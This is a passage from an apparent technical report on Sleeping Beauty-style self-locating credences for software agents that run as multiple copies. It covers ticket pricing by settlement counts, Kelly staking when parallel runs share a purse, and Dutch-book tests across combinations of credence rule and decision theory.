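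When the true time is 11:30, the prisoner's credence in heads is 1/3 if the earlier clock is right. If the later clock is right, the clocks read 10:30 and 11:30, and his credence is still 1/2. The average is 5/12, although he started at 1/2 and has made no mistake. Halpern's explanation is that the prisoner doesn't know when it is 11:30, so he has no reason to match his present credence to the one he will have then. An operator who samples an agent's credences at fixed times on the operator's own clock could find the same kind of drift even if the agent is reasoning correctly.

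## Set the price and the size of a bet

Suppose every run in the two-cluster example gets the same offer to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the job is on cluster A. Every run also applies the same policy, so the owner can work out a fair price before the first run starts, using the probabilities of the clusters and the terms of the ticket. The owner doesn't need to decide which credence a run should have.

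### Counting settlements

Let *x* be the price of the ticket and *s*(*w*) the number of tickets that the operator settles in world *w*. Under a policy that buys in every run, the owner gains 1 − *x* on each settled ticket if the claim is true and loses *x* on each if it is false. The policy breaks even ex ante when

*x* = the sum of P(*w*) × *s*(*w*) over worlds where the claim is true ÷ the sum of P(*w*) × *s*(*w*) over all worlds.

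If the operator settles every run's ticket, a job on cluster A settles one ticket and a job on cluster B settles ten, so the fair price is 0.8/(0.8 + 2), or about 29 cents. Over 1,000 jobs at a price of 50 cents, the owner would gain 50 cents on 800 tickets and lose 50 cents on 2,000, for a net loss of $600. At 29 cents, the gains and losses cancel.

If the operator instead picks one run per job at random and settles only that run's ticket, each cluster has one settlement, so the fair price is 80 cents. If the operator settles three of the ten tickets on B, the fair price is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57 cents.

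When the operator settles every ticket, this is the same arithmetic as thirding. But a run can be offered two tickets at once, one that the operator settles in every run and one settled only once per job. The run should pay up to 29 cents for the first and up to 80 cents for the second. It has only one credence in A, so at least one of these prices differs from that credence.

Halpern describes a bet that an agent can misprice. Each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can pay $20 for a ticket that pays $30 if the coin landed tails, but the bet counts only once per trial. The ticket is worth $15, because it pays $30 in half of all trials. A thirder, who gives tails a probability of 2/3 when she wakes, might multiply 2/3 by $30 and conclude that $20 is a fair price. A more careful thirder would get $15. She considers the three possible wakings equally likely, but the bet doesn't count at one of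 the two tails wakings. That leaves one heads waking and one tails waking where it counts, so the ticket has an even chance of paying $30.

Counting settlements also helps price bets in the case of the stranger who has a one in a million chance of running ten million copies of the agent. If the operator settles only the original run's bet, there is one settlement whether or not the copies exist. A ticket that pays $1 if they exist is then worth one ten-thousandth of a cent, no matter how confident a thirding run is that it is a copy. An operator usually knows much more about which bets it will settle than about how many copies other people are running.

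### Why the price does not reveal the credence

In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock used betting odds to argue for thirding, the view that Sleeping Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3. If at every waking she buys a ticket that pays $1 on heads, she buys one ticket if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, so the fair price of each ticket is 1/3 of a dollar. Hitchcock concluded that her credence should match this price. *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (Bradley and Leitgeb, 2006) accepts the price but rejects the conclusion, using two cases in which a fair price and a credence differ.

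In the first case, someone has tossed a fair coin and offers you a bet on heads. The money on both sides is real if the coin landed tails, but if it landed heads, all the notes are forgeries that nobody can tell from real ones. The offer looks the same either way, so your credence in heads should stay at 1/2. But you should refuse the bet at any odds, because you can lose real money and win only forgeries.

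In the second case, you seem to receive two offers to bet on heads, one after the other. If the coin landed tails, both are real. If it landed heads, one is real and the other is a hallucination, and you can't tell which. Bradley and Leitgeb give each of the four possible offers a probability of 1/4. An even-money bet of $1 on heads loses in two of the four, wins in one and has no effect in the fourth, which is the hallucination, so the expected loss is 25 cents. A ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 1/3 of a dollar, although your credence in heads is 1/2.

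The second case is useful because thirding and halving give the same credence in it. An operator could create a similar case by mixing live and sandboxed runs. Suppose both clusters run the agent ten times. On B all ten orders are live, but on A only one is live and a sandbox discards the other nine. Each cluster has ten runs, so all three rules for credence give A a probability of 0.8. But a ticket on A is still worth only 29 cents, because A has one settlement and B has ten.

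Bradley and Leitgeb think Sleeping Beauty is in the same position, except that she sleeps through the missing bet instead of hallucinating it. In their view, betting odds are a guide to credence only if the agent can detect any way the outcome affects the bet's size or existence.

Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, find this criticism unconvincing, though they also have doubts about Hitchcock's argument. A thirder can object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because in the hallucination case you have two experiences however the coin landed, while Sleeping Beauty has only one if it landed heads. This reply may be good, but it relies on the argument that being awake is evidence for tails, so the bets no longer support thirding independently.

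Draper and Pust's own argument uses a bet without this complication. In Yamada's description in *Beauty, Odds, and Credence*, the researchers offer the bet only after telling Sleeping Beauty that it is Monday, so they settle it exactly once, however the coin landed. In the two-cluster example, the corresponding ticket goes only to a run that knows it is the first. The ticket is worth 80 cents, which matches the run's credence under thirding and double halving. An agent that halves and pays based on its credence of 0.98 could overpay by 18 cents. This is evidence against halving, but it doesn't help to choose between thirding and double halving.

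Yamada adds that price and credence can differ without any confusion about time or place. Suppose the government refunds half of every losing bet. A ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads is then worth about 67 cents, because a buyer at that price is equally likely to gain or lose about 33 cents. The buyer's credence in heads is still 1/2, even though the price is about 2/3 of the payout.

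### How the decision theory changes the price

The price a run will pay also depends on whether it treats the other runs' purchases as relevant to its own choice. Suppose the operator settles every ticket. A halving run that follows causal decision theory has a credence of 0.8 in A and considers only its own ticket, so it will pay up to 80 cents. If it follows evidential decision theory, it treats its own purchase as a sign that all ten runs on B would buy. At a price of *x* dollars, it expects to gain 1 − *x* dollars with probability 0.8 and lose 10*x* dollars with probability 0.2, so it will pay only up to about 29 cents.

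A thirding run sets the right price if it follows causal decision theory. If it follows evidential decision theory instead, it will pay only 4 cents, because it counts the ten runs on B twice, once in its credence and again in its payoff.

| Credence rule and decision theory | Price if the operator settles every ticket | Price if the operator settles one random ticket per job |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding, causal | 0.29 | 0.80 |
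| Thirding, evidential | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Halving, causal | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Halving, evidential | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Ex ante calculation | 0.29 | 0.80 |

Thirding with causal decision theory and halving with evidential decision theory both match the ex ante price, so an observer who sees a run pay 29 cents can't tell which pair it uses. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) makes the same point about Sleeping Beauty, whose choices reveal neither her credence nor her decision theory.

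Yamada argues that thirders who rely on causal decision theory get the right price but lose their best argument that it is right. The usual arguments for the price add up the results of several decisions, such as the owner's gains over 1,000 jobs, and no single run controls them all. Yamada's claim seems too strong, because someone who sets the policy before the first run causes all the later purchases, so a causal decision theorist can use the ex ante calculation at that point. The objection is stronger when a run has already started and the agent asks why it should care about the calculation.

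Yamada prefers double halving, which gives the right price for both the ticket at every waking and the ticket on Monday, as long as the agent doesn't use causal decision theory. The random numbers that lower a double halver's credence in A do not change this result. With ten possible numbers the credence is 0.38, but the run's purchase is then evidence only about runs that see the same number. If B is true, the run should expect about 1.54 of those, including itself. The price is therefore 0.38/(0.38 + 0.62 × 1.54), which is still 29 cents.

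If several combinations of credence and decision theory lead to the same price, a designer may wonder whether credence matters. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, argues that betting odds, not credences, should guide an agent that may occupy several positions in one world. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* denies that credences and betting odds differ here and argues that a halver who accepts losing combinations of bets need not be irrational. Rees's approach is easier to apply for a designer who only wants to price tickets, because the settlement formula gives the odds directly. An agent still needs a credence if it has to report how likely something is.

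### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* uses only the probabilities that everyone accepts before the experiment starts, what each copy cares about, and the fact that identical copies decide alike. It leaves disputed credences out of the calculation. In his main example, each time Sleeping Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and he asks how much she should pay for it.

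If all her wakings serve one goal, such as raising money for a cause, she can work out on Sunday how much to pay for each bet. The coin lands tails with probability 1/2, and she then gains 1 − *x* twice. Otherwise she loses *x* once. The expected gain is 1 − 3*x*/2, so she should pay up to 2/3 of a pound. The calculation is the same if each copy instead cares about the total welfare of all the copies.

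If each copy cares about the average welfare of the copies, two gains of 1 − *x* count as one. The expected gain is then (1 − *x*)/2 − *x*/2, so she should pay at most 1/2. The answer changes again if the average includes other people. With ten bystanders who gain and lose nothing, she should pay at most about 0.65, and with very many the maximum approaches 2/3. Halving had a similar difficulty with runs on other jobs.

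Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of selfish copies, using the example of two otherwise identical copies called Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Both exist if the coin lands tails, but only one, chosen with equal probability, exists if it lands heads. A *physically selfish* Beauty cares only about herself, so she is indifferent to what happens if Snow White alone exists. She loses *x* with probability 1/4 and gains 1 − *x* with probability 1/2, so the coupon is worth 2/3 to her. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty also identifies with whichever copy exists after heads, because that copy has the same mind. She loses *x* with probability 1/2 and gains 1 − *x* with probability 1/2, so the coupon is worth 1/2 to her.

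The same method gives these prices for a ticket on cluster A in the two-cluster example.

| What each run cares about | Armstrong's coupon on tails | Ticket on cluster A |
|---|---|---|
| A shared goal | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| The total for all runs | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| The average for all runs | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Itself, physically | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Itself, psychologically | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Most software agents that trade or place orders for one owner belong in the first row, because the money goes into the same account whichever run earns it. An operator that judges each job by its average profit per run would belong in the third row. Ten losses on B count as one in that average, so at a price of 50 cents the agent could score well on that measure while losing the owner $600 over 1,000 jobs.

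Armstrong derives these results from three principles. The first is that an agent can commit itself to a later decision, unless the later copy has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. This is enough when an original agent exists before the copies and they all share its goal. The second is that it doesn't matter how a decision problem came about, so the result also holds for copies that had no original, since they face the same choices as copies that did. The third, which Armstrong needs only for selfish copies, is that agents should decide alike in two situations if the same combinations of decisions are possible in both and lead to the same payoffs.

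The third principle is the most controversial. It excludes the possibility that one of two identical copies accepts an offer while the other refuses it. A causal decision theorist can object that this assumes evidential reasoning without arguing for it, since neither copy causes the other's choice. Armstrong replies that any agent, including a causal decision theorist, would want its future copies to follow the principle. This is a reason to build the principle into copies beforehand, but it doesn't fully explain why a selfish copy that already exists should follow it.

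For agents that are not identical, Armstrong introduces the *linking*, a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents can make. A linking is *self-confirming* if the agents make it true by believing it. For example, if two identical agents both believe that they will decide alike, they do. The belief that they will decide differently is not self-confirming, because they reason from it in the same way and still decide alike. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts self-confirming linkings with any other agent that would do the same, then maximises expected value assuming that those linkings hold.

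In one of Armstrong's examples, each copy has an independent 50% chance of liking the coupon's look and valuing it at 5 pence more. The copies can still rely on deciding alike if the price is below 2/3 of a pound, where both buy, or more than 5 pence above that, where both refuse. Between those prices, the belief that they will decide alike is no longer self-confirming. Two versions of a software agent with slightly different instructions could be in this position. The theory has no rule for how agents with different interests should divide the gains from cooperation. Armstrong also leaves aside cases in which the agents' decisions are likely, but not certain, to be linked.

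### How much to stake in successive runs

An agent can use a fair price to decide whether to buy a small ticket, but not to decide how much of its money to risk. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) considers a Sleeping Beauty who can stake any fraction of her current wealth at even odds each time she wakes. She doesn't know how much money she has, so she has to choose one fraction, *b*, to stake on tails at every waking.

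If the coin lands heads, she loses once and her wealth is multiplied by 1 − *b*. If it lands tails, she wins twice and her wealth is multiplied by (1 + *b*)². Staking everything maximises her expected wealth, but it leaves her with four times her money after tails and nothing after heads, so after several repetitions she would almost certainly be bankrupt.

Abramowitz therefore maximises long-run growth instead. Over many repetitions, about half the tosses land heads, so a typical pair of trials multiplies her wealth by

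(1 − *b*)(1 + *b*)².

The derivative is (1 + *b*)(1 − 3*b*), which is zero at *b* = 1/3. If she stakes a third of her current wealth at each waking, her wealth grows by about 8.9% per trial. This applies the *Kelly criterion*, a rule John Kelly published in 1956 for choosing the stakes that make wealth grow fastest in the long run.

For a single bet at even odds, the Kelly stake is twice the probability of winning, minus one. A stake of 1/3 therefore matches the thirder's credence of 2/3 in tails. But the calculation above reached that stake using only the coin's original probability of 1/2 and the number of wakings. Abramowitz shows that both approaches maximise the same function, apart from a constant factor. An agent's credence therefore can't be inferred from its growth-maximising stake, just as it can't be inferred from its fair price. A halver who applied the Kelly formula to a credence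 of 1/2, without allowing for the second waking, would stake nothing and miss the growth. Abramowitz also uses growth rates to argue that halvers, unlike thirders, are exposed to guaranteed losses.

He calls it a mistake to assume that Sleeping Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets, and illustrates this with a coin toss from Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann. A player's stake grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% per toss, but one head and one tail multiply the stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. A player who reinvests everything has about 0.5% of the original money left after 50 heads and 50 tails.

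This is a good reason not to maximise expected wealth when the stakes are large and the agent reinvests its winnings. Expected value is still a reasonable measure for small stakes, because when each run risks a tiny part of the purse, the bets that increase long-run growth are almost exactly those that are favourable at the settlement-weighted price. An owner may also care about something other than growth, especially if the agent will do the job only once.

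### How much to stake in parallel copies

Abramowitz points out that many independent plays in parallel are much safer than a sequence of plays with the same money, because the gains and losses average out. Parallel copies of one agent often lack this protection, since they may all bet on the same fact. He doesn't work out that case, and the calculations for parallel copies below are original to this report.

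Suppose one copy runs if a fair coin lands heads and two run at once if it lands tails. Each copy stakes a fraction *f* of the same starting purse on tails, at even odds. Heads multiplies the purse by 1 − *f*. Tails multiplies it by 1 + 2*f*, because both copies win but neither can reinvest the other's winnings. A typical pair of trials multiplies the purse by

(1 − *f*)(1 + 2*f*).

The derivative is 1 − 4*f*, so each copy should stake 1/4 of the purse. The purse then grows by about 6.1% per trial, compared with 8.9% for successive runs. Thirding gives a credence of 2/3 in tails in both cases, so an agent can't choose its stake from its credence alone. It also needs to know whether other runs bet from the same purse before the operator settles the agent's bet.

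When the bets settle matters more than whether the runs overlap. If an operator restarts an agent ten times in a week but settles all its bets on Friday, the ten bets are open together, so the runs count as parallel copies for sizing the bets.

The difference is more dangerous when the world with many copies is the one in which they lose. In the two-cluster example, suppose that tickets on A cost 20 cents and the operator settles them all. This is below the fair price of 29 cents, so the agent should buy some. Each dollar staked gains $4 on A and is lost on B. If the ten runs on B are successive and each stakes a fraction *b* of the current purse, the average growth factor per job is

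(1 + 4*b*)^0.8 × (1 − *b*)^2.

The exponent 2 is ten runs multiplied by a probability of 0.2. The best value of *b* is 10.7%, which is also the Kelly stake for a single bet with a credence of 0.286. If the ten runs are parallel and each stakes a fraction *f* of the starting purse, the growth factor is

(1 + 4*f*)^0.8 × (1 − 10*f*)^0.2,

and the best value of *f* is only 3%.

| Arrangement | Stake per run | Purse after A | Purse after B | Average growth per job |
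|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successive runs, share of current purse | 10.7% | 1.43 | 0.32 | 6.0% |
| Parallel runs, share of starting purse | 3.0% | 1.12 | 0.70 | 2.0% |
| Parallel runs that use the successive stake | 10.7% | 1.43 | −0.07 | Ruin |

In the last row, each copy has the thirder's credence and correctly applies the usual Kelly formula to its own bet, but the ten copies on B together stake 107% of the purse. If each copy instead used a credence of 0.8 in the same formula, it would stake 75% of the purse, and the ten together would stake 750%.

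### Limiting the total stake

When several runs bet from one account (a *shared purse*), the limit should apply to their total stake. A separate limit for each run is safe only if someone also controls how many runs can bet at once.

Suppose an owner has $100,000 and runs 50 copies of a trading agent. The copies all read the same news, correctly conclude that a claim has a 60% chance of being true, and can bet on it at even odds. For a single bet, the Kelly stake is 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20% of the bankroll. The 50 bets win or lose together, so they amount to one bet, and the copies should stake $20,000 in total, or $400 each. If the owner repeats this over many rounds, always staking 20% of the current bankroll, the bankroll grows by about 2.0% per round.

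A limit of 1% per copy can put more at risk than one bet of 20%, because 50 copies that each stake $1,000 on the same claim put half the purse on it. The purse then grows by half with probability 0.6 and halves with probability 0.4. In the long run it shrinks by about 3.3% per round, although every bet is favourable. If the 50 copies instead staked 1% each on 50 unrelated claims with the same odds and probability, the purse would grow by nearly 10% per round.

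An owner can enforce a total limit through a ledger that accepts or rejects each order, but the limit may change the fair price. Suppose the ledger in the two-cluster example accepts at most three orders per job and silently discards the rest. If the job is on B, the operator now settles three tickets instead of ten, so the fair price of a ticket on A rises from 29 to 57 cents. The discards have to be silent because a run that learned of a rejection would know it was on B and would pay nothing for the ticket.

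## Check whether a series of bets guarantees a loss

An agent that misprices a ticket loses money on average, but it may make money on any one job. A bookmaker who chooses the bets carefully can sometimes make the loss certain. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that the agent would accept one by one as the bookmaker offers them, but that together lose it money whatever happens. The bookmaker may offer some of the bets before the first run and others during the runs. Philosophers use Dutch books to argue that a credence is irrational. A designer can also use them to check whether runs that share a purse will lose money together even though each run accepts only bets that look favourable.

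### How to run the test

The test has four steps.

1. List the possible worlds with their probabilities, and every bet that the bookmaker will offer before or during the runs.
2. For each bet, write down what it pays in each world and how many runs receive the offer there.
3. Apply the agent's rule for accepting bets to each offer separately, using the credence and decision theory that the agent would use at that moment.
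4. Add up the accepted bets in each world, counting a bet once for every run that accepts it. If every total is negative, the agent has accepted a Dutch book.

Consider an agent in the two-cluster example that halves and follows causal decision theory. Before the start, a bookmaker offers it a bet that loses 50 cents if the job goes to cluster A and gains $3 if it goes to B. The expected value is −$0.40 + $0.60, or 20 cents, so the agent accepts. The bookmaker then offers every run a ticket on A for 70 cents. Each run has a credence of 0.8 in A and considers only its own ticket, so it expects to gain 0.8 × $0.30 − 0.2 × $0.70, or 10 cents, and buys the ticket.

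| Bet | Job on A | Job on B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | −0.50 | +3.00 |
| Tickets, all runs together | +0.30 | −7.00 |
| Total | −0.20 | −4.00 |

If the runs accept bets that are unfavourable overall, the bookmaker can always find a first bet that guarantees a loss. Suppose the runs' bets have a combined ex ante value of −*v*. Before the start, the bookmaker offers a bet that cancels the combined payoff of the runs' bets in each world, and charges slightly less than *v* for it. The agent accepts this bet because it has a small positive expected value, but loses nearly *v* overall in every world. In the example, *v* is $1.16.

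Conversely, an agent is safe from a guaranteed loss if its runs accept only bets with a positive ex ante expected value. The sum of those bets also has a positive expected value, so it cannot be negative in every world. This assumes that the payoffs add up, and that accepting a bet doesn't change which runs occur or what the other bets pay.

### What the bookmaker may know

A sure loss doesn't show that an agent is irrational if the bookmaker uses information that the agent lacks. The philosopher Rachael Briggs gave an example in 2010. If you think rain tomorrow is as likely as not, you will pay $5 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, and the same for a ticket that pays $10 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who knows tomorrow's weather can sell you only the losing ticket. You are then certain to lose, even though your credence of 1/2 was reasonable.

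The same flaw is easy to miss in Sleeping Beauty, where two bets seem to form a Dutch book against a thirder. On Sunday, the bookmaker sells her a $15 ticket that pays $30 if the coin lands heads. On Monday, he sells her Halpern's $20 ticket, which pays $30 if the coin landed tails. She considers that price fair because her credence in tails is 2/3. She has paid $35, and exactly one of the tickets will pay $30, so she loses $5 however the coin landed.

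The loss is certain only if she expects an offer at every waking and the bookmaker leaves one out. If he sells the $20 ticket at every waking, then after tails she buys it on both Monday and Tuesday, pays $55 in all and collects $60. If he sells it only on Monday and she knows this, she can infer from the offer that it is Monday. Her credence in tails then falls to 1/2, so the ticket is worth only $15 to her and she refuses it.

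Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, avoided this flaw by having the bookmaker sleep alongside Beauty, wake when she does and forget what she forgets. He then can't tell Monday from Tuesday, so he must offer the same bet at every waking. For a software agent, the equivalent is a bookmaking program that restarts from its own checkpoint whenever the agent restarts. Hitchcock also pointed out that the bookmaker's ignorance of the day wouldn't make the bets fair if someone else stopped him from making his offer on Tuesday. The condition therefore applies to the whole process that produces the offers, not just to what the bookmaker knows.

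Briggs preferred to state the condition in terms of what the agent knows, because a bookmaker can mislead someone without knowing it. Under her condition, a set of bets is a Dutch book only if the agent would accept them while fully informed about how the bookmaker offers them. A designer can check this by giving the agent the complete schedule of offers before the test.

An unfair series of bets may still cost an owner money. In the two-cluster example, suppose a trader can see where the job is and offers tickets on A for 10 cents only when the job is on B. If the runs don't know this, all ten will buy a worthless ticket. The owner should stop trading with the trader, but the losses don't show whether the agent's credences were right.

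### Hitchcock's bets against the halver

Hitchcock used a fair series of bets to argue for thirding. Conitzer gives a version with whole-dollar payoffs in *Sleeping Beauty and games of imperfect recall*.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −12 | +13 |
| Monday waking | +11 | −10 |
| Tuesday waking | none | −10 |
| Total | −1 | −7 |

On Sunday everyone agrees that heads has a probability of 1/2, so the first bet has an expected gain of 50 cents and anyone would take it. A halver still gives heads 1/2 when she wakes. If she considers only the bet in front of her, she expects to gain another 50 cents (0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 10) and accepts. After tails she accepts the waking bet twice, so she loses money overall however the coin landed. A thirder who reasons causally expects to lose $3 on the waking bet and refuses it. She is left with only the Sunday bet, which loses on heads but wins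 on tails.

This series of bets is fair, because the bookmaker offers the same bet at every waking and Beauty can know the whole plan in advance. But the argument depends on her reasoning causally. An evidential halver expects that if the coin landed tails, she will make the same choice on both days. She compares a gain of $11 with a loss of $20, expects to lose $4.50 by accepting, and refuses. Frank Arntzenius had already made this point in 2002 about a similar set of bets, comparing Beauty's two wakings to the players in a prisoner's dilemma.

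Briggs found a different series of bets that exploits an evidential thirder. With convenient amounts, it looks like this.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +17 | −14 |
| Monday waking | −19 | +6 |
| Tuesday waking | none | +6 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50. At each waking, the evidential thirder gives tails a credence of 2/3 and expects to win the $6 twice if she accepts. She values the waking bet at 2/3 × 12 − 1/3 × 19, or about $1.67, so she takes it. The same double counting led to a price of 4 cents for a ticket on cluster A. A causal thirder refuses the waking bet because she counts only one payment of $6. An evidential halver also refuses, because she counts both payments but gives tails a credence of only 1/2.

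Briggs also proved that causal thirders and evidential halvers are immune to Dutch books, assuming that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Let *N* be the number of wakings in a world and *X* what the bet pays at each waking. A causal thirder includes *N* in her credence and an evidential halver includes it in the payoff, so both accept the bet exactly when the sum of P(*w*) × *N*(*w*) × *X*(*w*) over all worlds is positive. That sum is the bet's expected value before the experiment begins. Milano instead attributes the thirder's immunity to thirding's agreement with the standard Bayesian principles.

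### A bet on a known Monday

In Draper and Pust's Dutch book against Lewis's form of halving, Beauty receives the second bet only after hearing that it is Monday. She places each bet only once, so it doesn't matter whether she reasons causally or evidentially.

For example, the bookmaker might again offer Beauty a bet on Sunday that loses $12 on heads and wins $13 on tails. On Monday, after telling her the day, he offers a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $15 on tails. If her credence in heads is now 2/3, she expects to gain about $1.67 from the second bet and accepts it, so she loses $2 overall however the coin lands. A thirder or a double halver would now have a credence of 1/2 in heads, expect to lose $2.50 on the Monday bet and refuse it.

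Briggs took this as a reason for halvers to adopt double halving. Hitchcock's bets still guarantee a loss for a double halver who reasons causally, because she assigns heads a probability of 1/2 before she learns the day and considers only one waking at a time.

### Conitzer's coloured rooms

Until 2015, evidential reasoners who used double halving seemed as safe from guaranteed losses as causal reasoners who used thirding. Conitzer then devised a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem in which evidential reasoners accept bets that guarantee a loss, whichever rule they use to set their credences. Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday and forgets Monday's waking. One fair coin determines whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second fair coin determines whether her room on Tuesday is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. The bookmaker offers one bet on Sunday and another whenever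 she wakes in a white or black room, but none when she wakes in a grey room.

| Monday, then Tuesday | Probability | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Tuesday bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, grey | 1/4 | +22 | −24 | none | −2 |
| Black, grey | 1/4 | +22 | −24 | none | −2 |
| White, black | 1/4 | −20 | +9 | +9 | −2 |
| Black, white | 1/4 | −20 | +9 | +9 | −2 |

The Sunday bet has an expected value of $1, so she accepts it. Suppose she wakes in a white room. This rules out the world where a black room is followed by a grey one. Each of the other three worlds contains exactly one white waking, so thirding, halving and double halving all assign each of these worlds probability 1/3.

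If she reasons causally, she considers only the current bet, which loses $24 in one world and gains $9 in the other two. She expects to lose $2 and refuses. If she reasons evidentially, she takes her choice in the white room as a sign of what she would do in a black one. She therefore expects to win $9 twice in the two worlds without a grey room. She expects to gain 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24, or $4, by accepting, so she accepts. By the same reasoning she accepts in a black room, and she loses $2 in every world.

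Her mistake is to ignore the world she has ruled out. Being disposed to accept in black rooms costs her $24 when a black room is followed by a grey one. In a white room she knows this hasn't happened, so she counts the disposition's gains in other worlds but leaves out this loss.

Conitzer suggests that a causal thirder might blame the problem on two mistakes. An evidential reasoner counts the effect of her act once for every waking like the present one, and a halver doesn't increase her credence in a world in proportion to the number of wakings in it that she can't distinguish from the present one. In ordinary Sleeping Beauty these mistakes cancel out, because the wakings that are alike are also the ones she can't tell apart. They don't cancel out with white and black wakings, which are alike but which she can tell apart.

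An evidential reasoner could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one, as in the version of the theory that Tewolde and colleagues use. Conitzer finds this restriction unreasonable, because seeing someone treat the person on her left kindly makes you more confident that she would be kind to a person on her right. He also notes that the link need not be perfect. Here, accepting in one room only has to raise the probability of accepting in the other by more than a third. A program that treats the two colours symmetrically will make the same choice in both rooms, so for software the link can be very strong.

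Conitzer also describes a version without memory loss, in which two people who think in exactly the same way, White and Black, bet from a joint account. Only White wakes with probability 1/4, only Black wakes with probability 1/4, and both wake with probability 1/2. Each takes half of the Sunday bet and is offered the second bet on waking. If both reason evidentially, the account loses $2 in every case. The same applies to parallel copies that share an account, so giving them serial numbers doesn't protect them if each still treats its choice as evidence about the others' choices.

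Request identifiers can create the same problem in the two-cluster example. Suppose each run sees an independent random number from one to ten, and the agent double halves, so its credence in A is 0.38. If it assumes that only runs with the same number will choose as it does, it still prices a ticket on A at 29 cents. If it assumes that all ten runs on B will choose as it does, whatever number they see, its price falls to about 6 cents, so it will sell such tickets for 10 cents.

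An agent that sells one in every run loses 90 cents on A and gains $1 on B. Before the start, a bookmaker can also offer the agent a bet that gains 85 cents on A and loses $1.50 on B. That bet has a positive expected value on its own, but combined with the sales it leaves the agent with a loss of 5 cents on A and 50 cents on B.

### Bets as a share of wealth

Abramowitz objects that Hitchcock's argument relies on expected value, which Abramowitz rejects as a guide to Beauty's bets. He instead considers a Beauty who accepts a bet only if it would make her wealth grow in the long run. This change weakens Hitchcock's argument less than it seems to, because a halver who applies this test to one bet at a time would still accept the $12 Sunday bet if she had more than $156, and the waking bet if she had more than $110.

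Abramowitz proves two theorems about bettors of this kind. One is that a thirder who accepts only bets that make her wealth grow can't fall for a Dutch book. Let *s*(H) and *s*(T) be the factors by which the Sunday bet multiplies her wealth after heads and tails, and let *r*(H) and *r*(T) be the factors for a single waking bet. Her two conditions for accepting are

*s*(H) × *s*(T) > 1 and *r*(H) × *r*(T)² > 1.

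The square appears because she considers tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes. Her final wealth is her original wealth times *s*(H) × *r*(H) after heads, and times *s*(T) × *r*(T)² after tails. The product of these two factors equals the product of the left-hand sides of her two conditions, which is greater than 1, so her wealth can't shrink in both cases.

The other theorem is that a halver can accept a Dutch book even if she applies the same growth test. Suppose the Sunday bet takes 35% of her wealth on heads and doubles her wealth on tails. Each waking bet adds 50% on heads and takes 31% on tails. On Sunday, the product of the factors is 0.65 × 2 = 1.30, so she accepts. When she wakes, she gives the two outcomes equal weight and gets 1.50 × 0.69 = 1.035, so she accepts again. After heads she has 0.65 × 1.50, or 97.5% of her original wealth. After tails she has 2 × 0.69 × 0.69,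 or about 95.2%.

This halver assesses each waking bet separately, as a causal reasoner would. An evidential halver would take both wakings after tails into account, get 1.50 × 0.69 × 0.69, or about 0.71, and refuse the bet. She accepts bets under the same condition as the thirder, so the proof that protects the thirder also applies to her. Abramowitz's results therefore count against causal halving but not against evidential halving.

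Both theorems assume that the experimenter fixes the waking bet before the experiment and offers the same bet at every waking, regardless of the coin, the day or Beauty's earlier choices. These restrictions make the bets fair, but they also exclude Conitzer's rooms, where Beauty has different information at different wakings.

### Which combinations are open to exploitation

The table covers Dutch books that satisfy the fairness condition. In the column for coloured rooms, an evidential agent treats its choice in a white room as evidence about its choice in a black one.

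| Credence rule and decision theory | Same bet at every waking | Bet after learning it is Monday | Coloured rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving, causal | Exploitable (Hitchcock) | Exploitable (Draper and Pust) | Safe |
| Halving, evidential | Safe | Exploitable (Draper and Pust) | Exploitable (Conitzer) |
| Double halving, causal | Exploitable (Hitchcock) | Safe | Safe |
| Double halving, evidential | Safe | Safe | Exploitable (Conitzer) |
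| Thirding, causal | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Thirding, evidential | Exploitable (Briggs) | Safe | Exploitable (Conitzer) |

Only causal thirding avoids a sure loss in every column. But Korzukhin (2020) argues in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* that a causal thirder accepts a sure loss in a generalised Sleeping Beauty case. He blames causal decision theory (CDT) for letting a decision depend on the values of outcomes that the agent knows are impossible. His argument would favour halving if combined with Briggs's result about evidential thirders, and would count against CDT if combined with Hitchcock's result.

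A causal thirder is safe whenever the bets' payoffs add up and accepting one bet doesn't affect the others or which runs occur, so Korzukhin's case must violate one of these conditions. Many software tasks also violate one, for instance when one run's trade moves the price that the next run faces. A designer who chooses causal thirding because of the table should therefore check that the agent's bets meet these conditions. If Korzukhin is right, every combination in the table is exploitable in some case. An evidential double halver can still avoid the loss from Conitzer's bets by treating its choices as linked only when it makes them with the same information, but it then needs a reason to ignore the other links.

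Even a fair Dutch book does not necessarily show that any run's beliefs are wrong. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* makes this point with a game between two people who have forgotten nothing. You and another player each receive a closed box. A fair coin toss determines whether both boxes contain $60 or both are empty. If you open your box, you keep the $60 if it is there and pay $40 if the box is empty. You also pay $40 if the other player opens an empty box.

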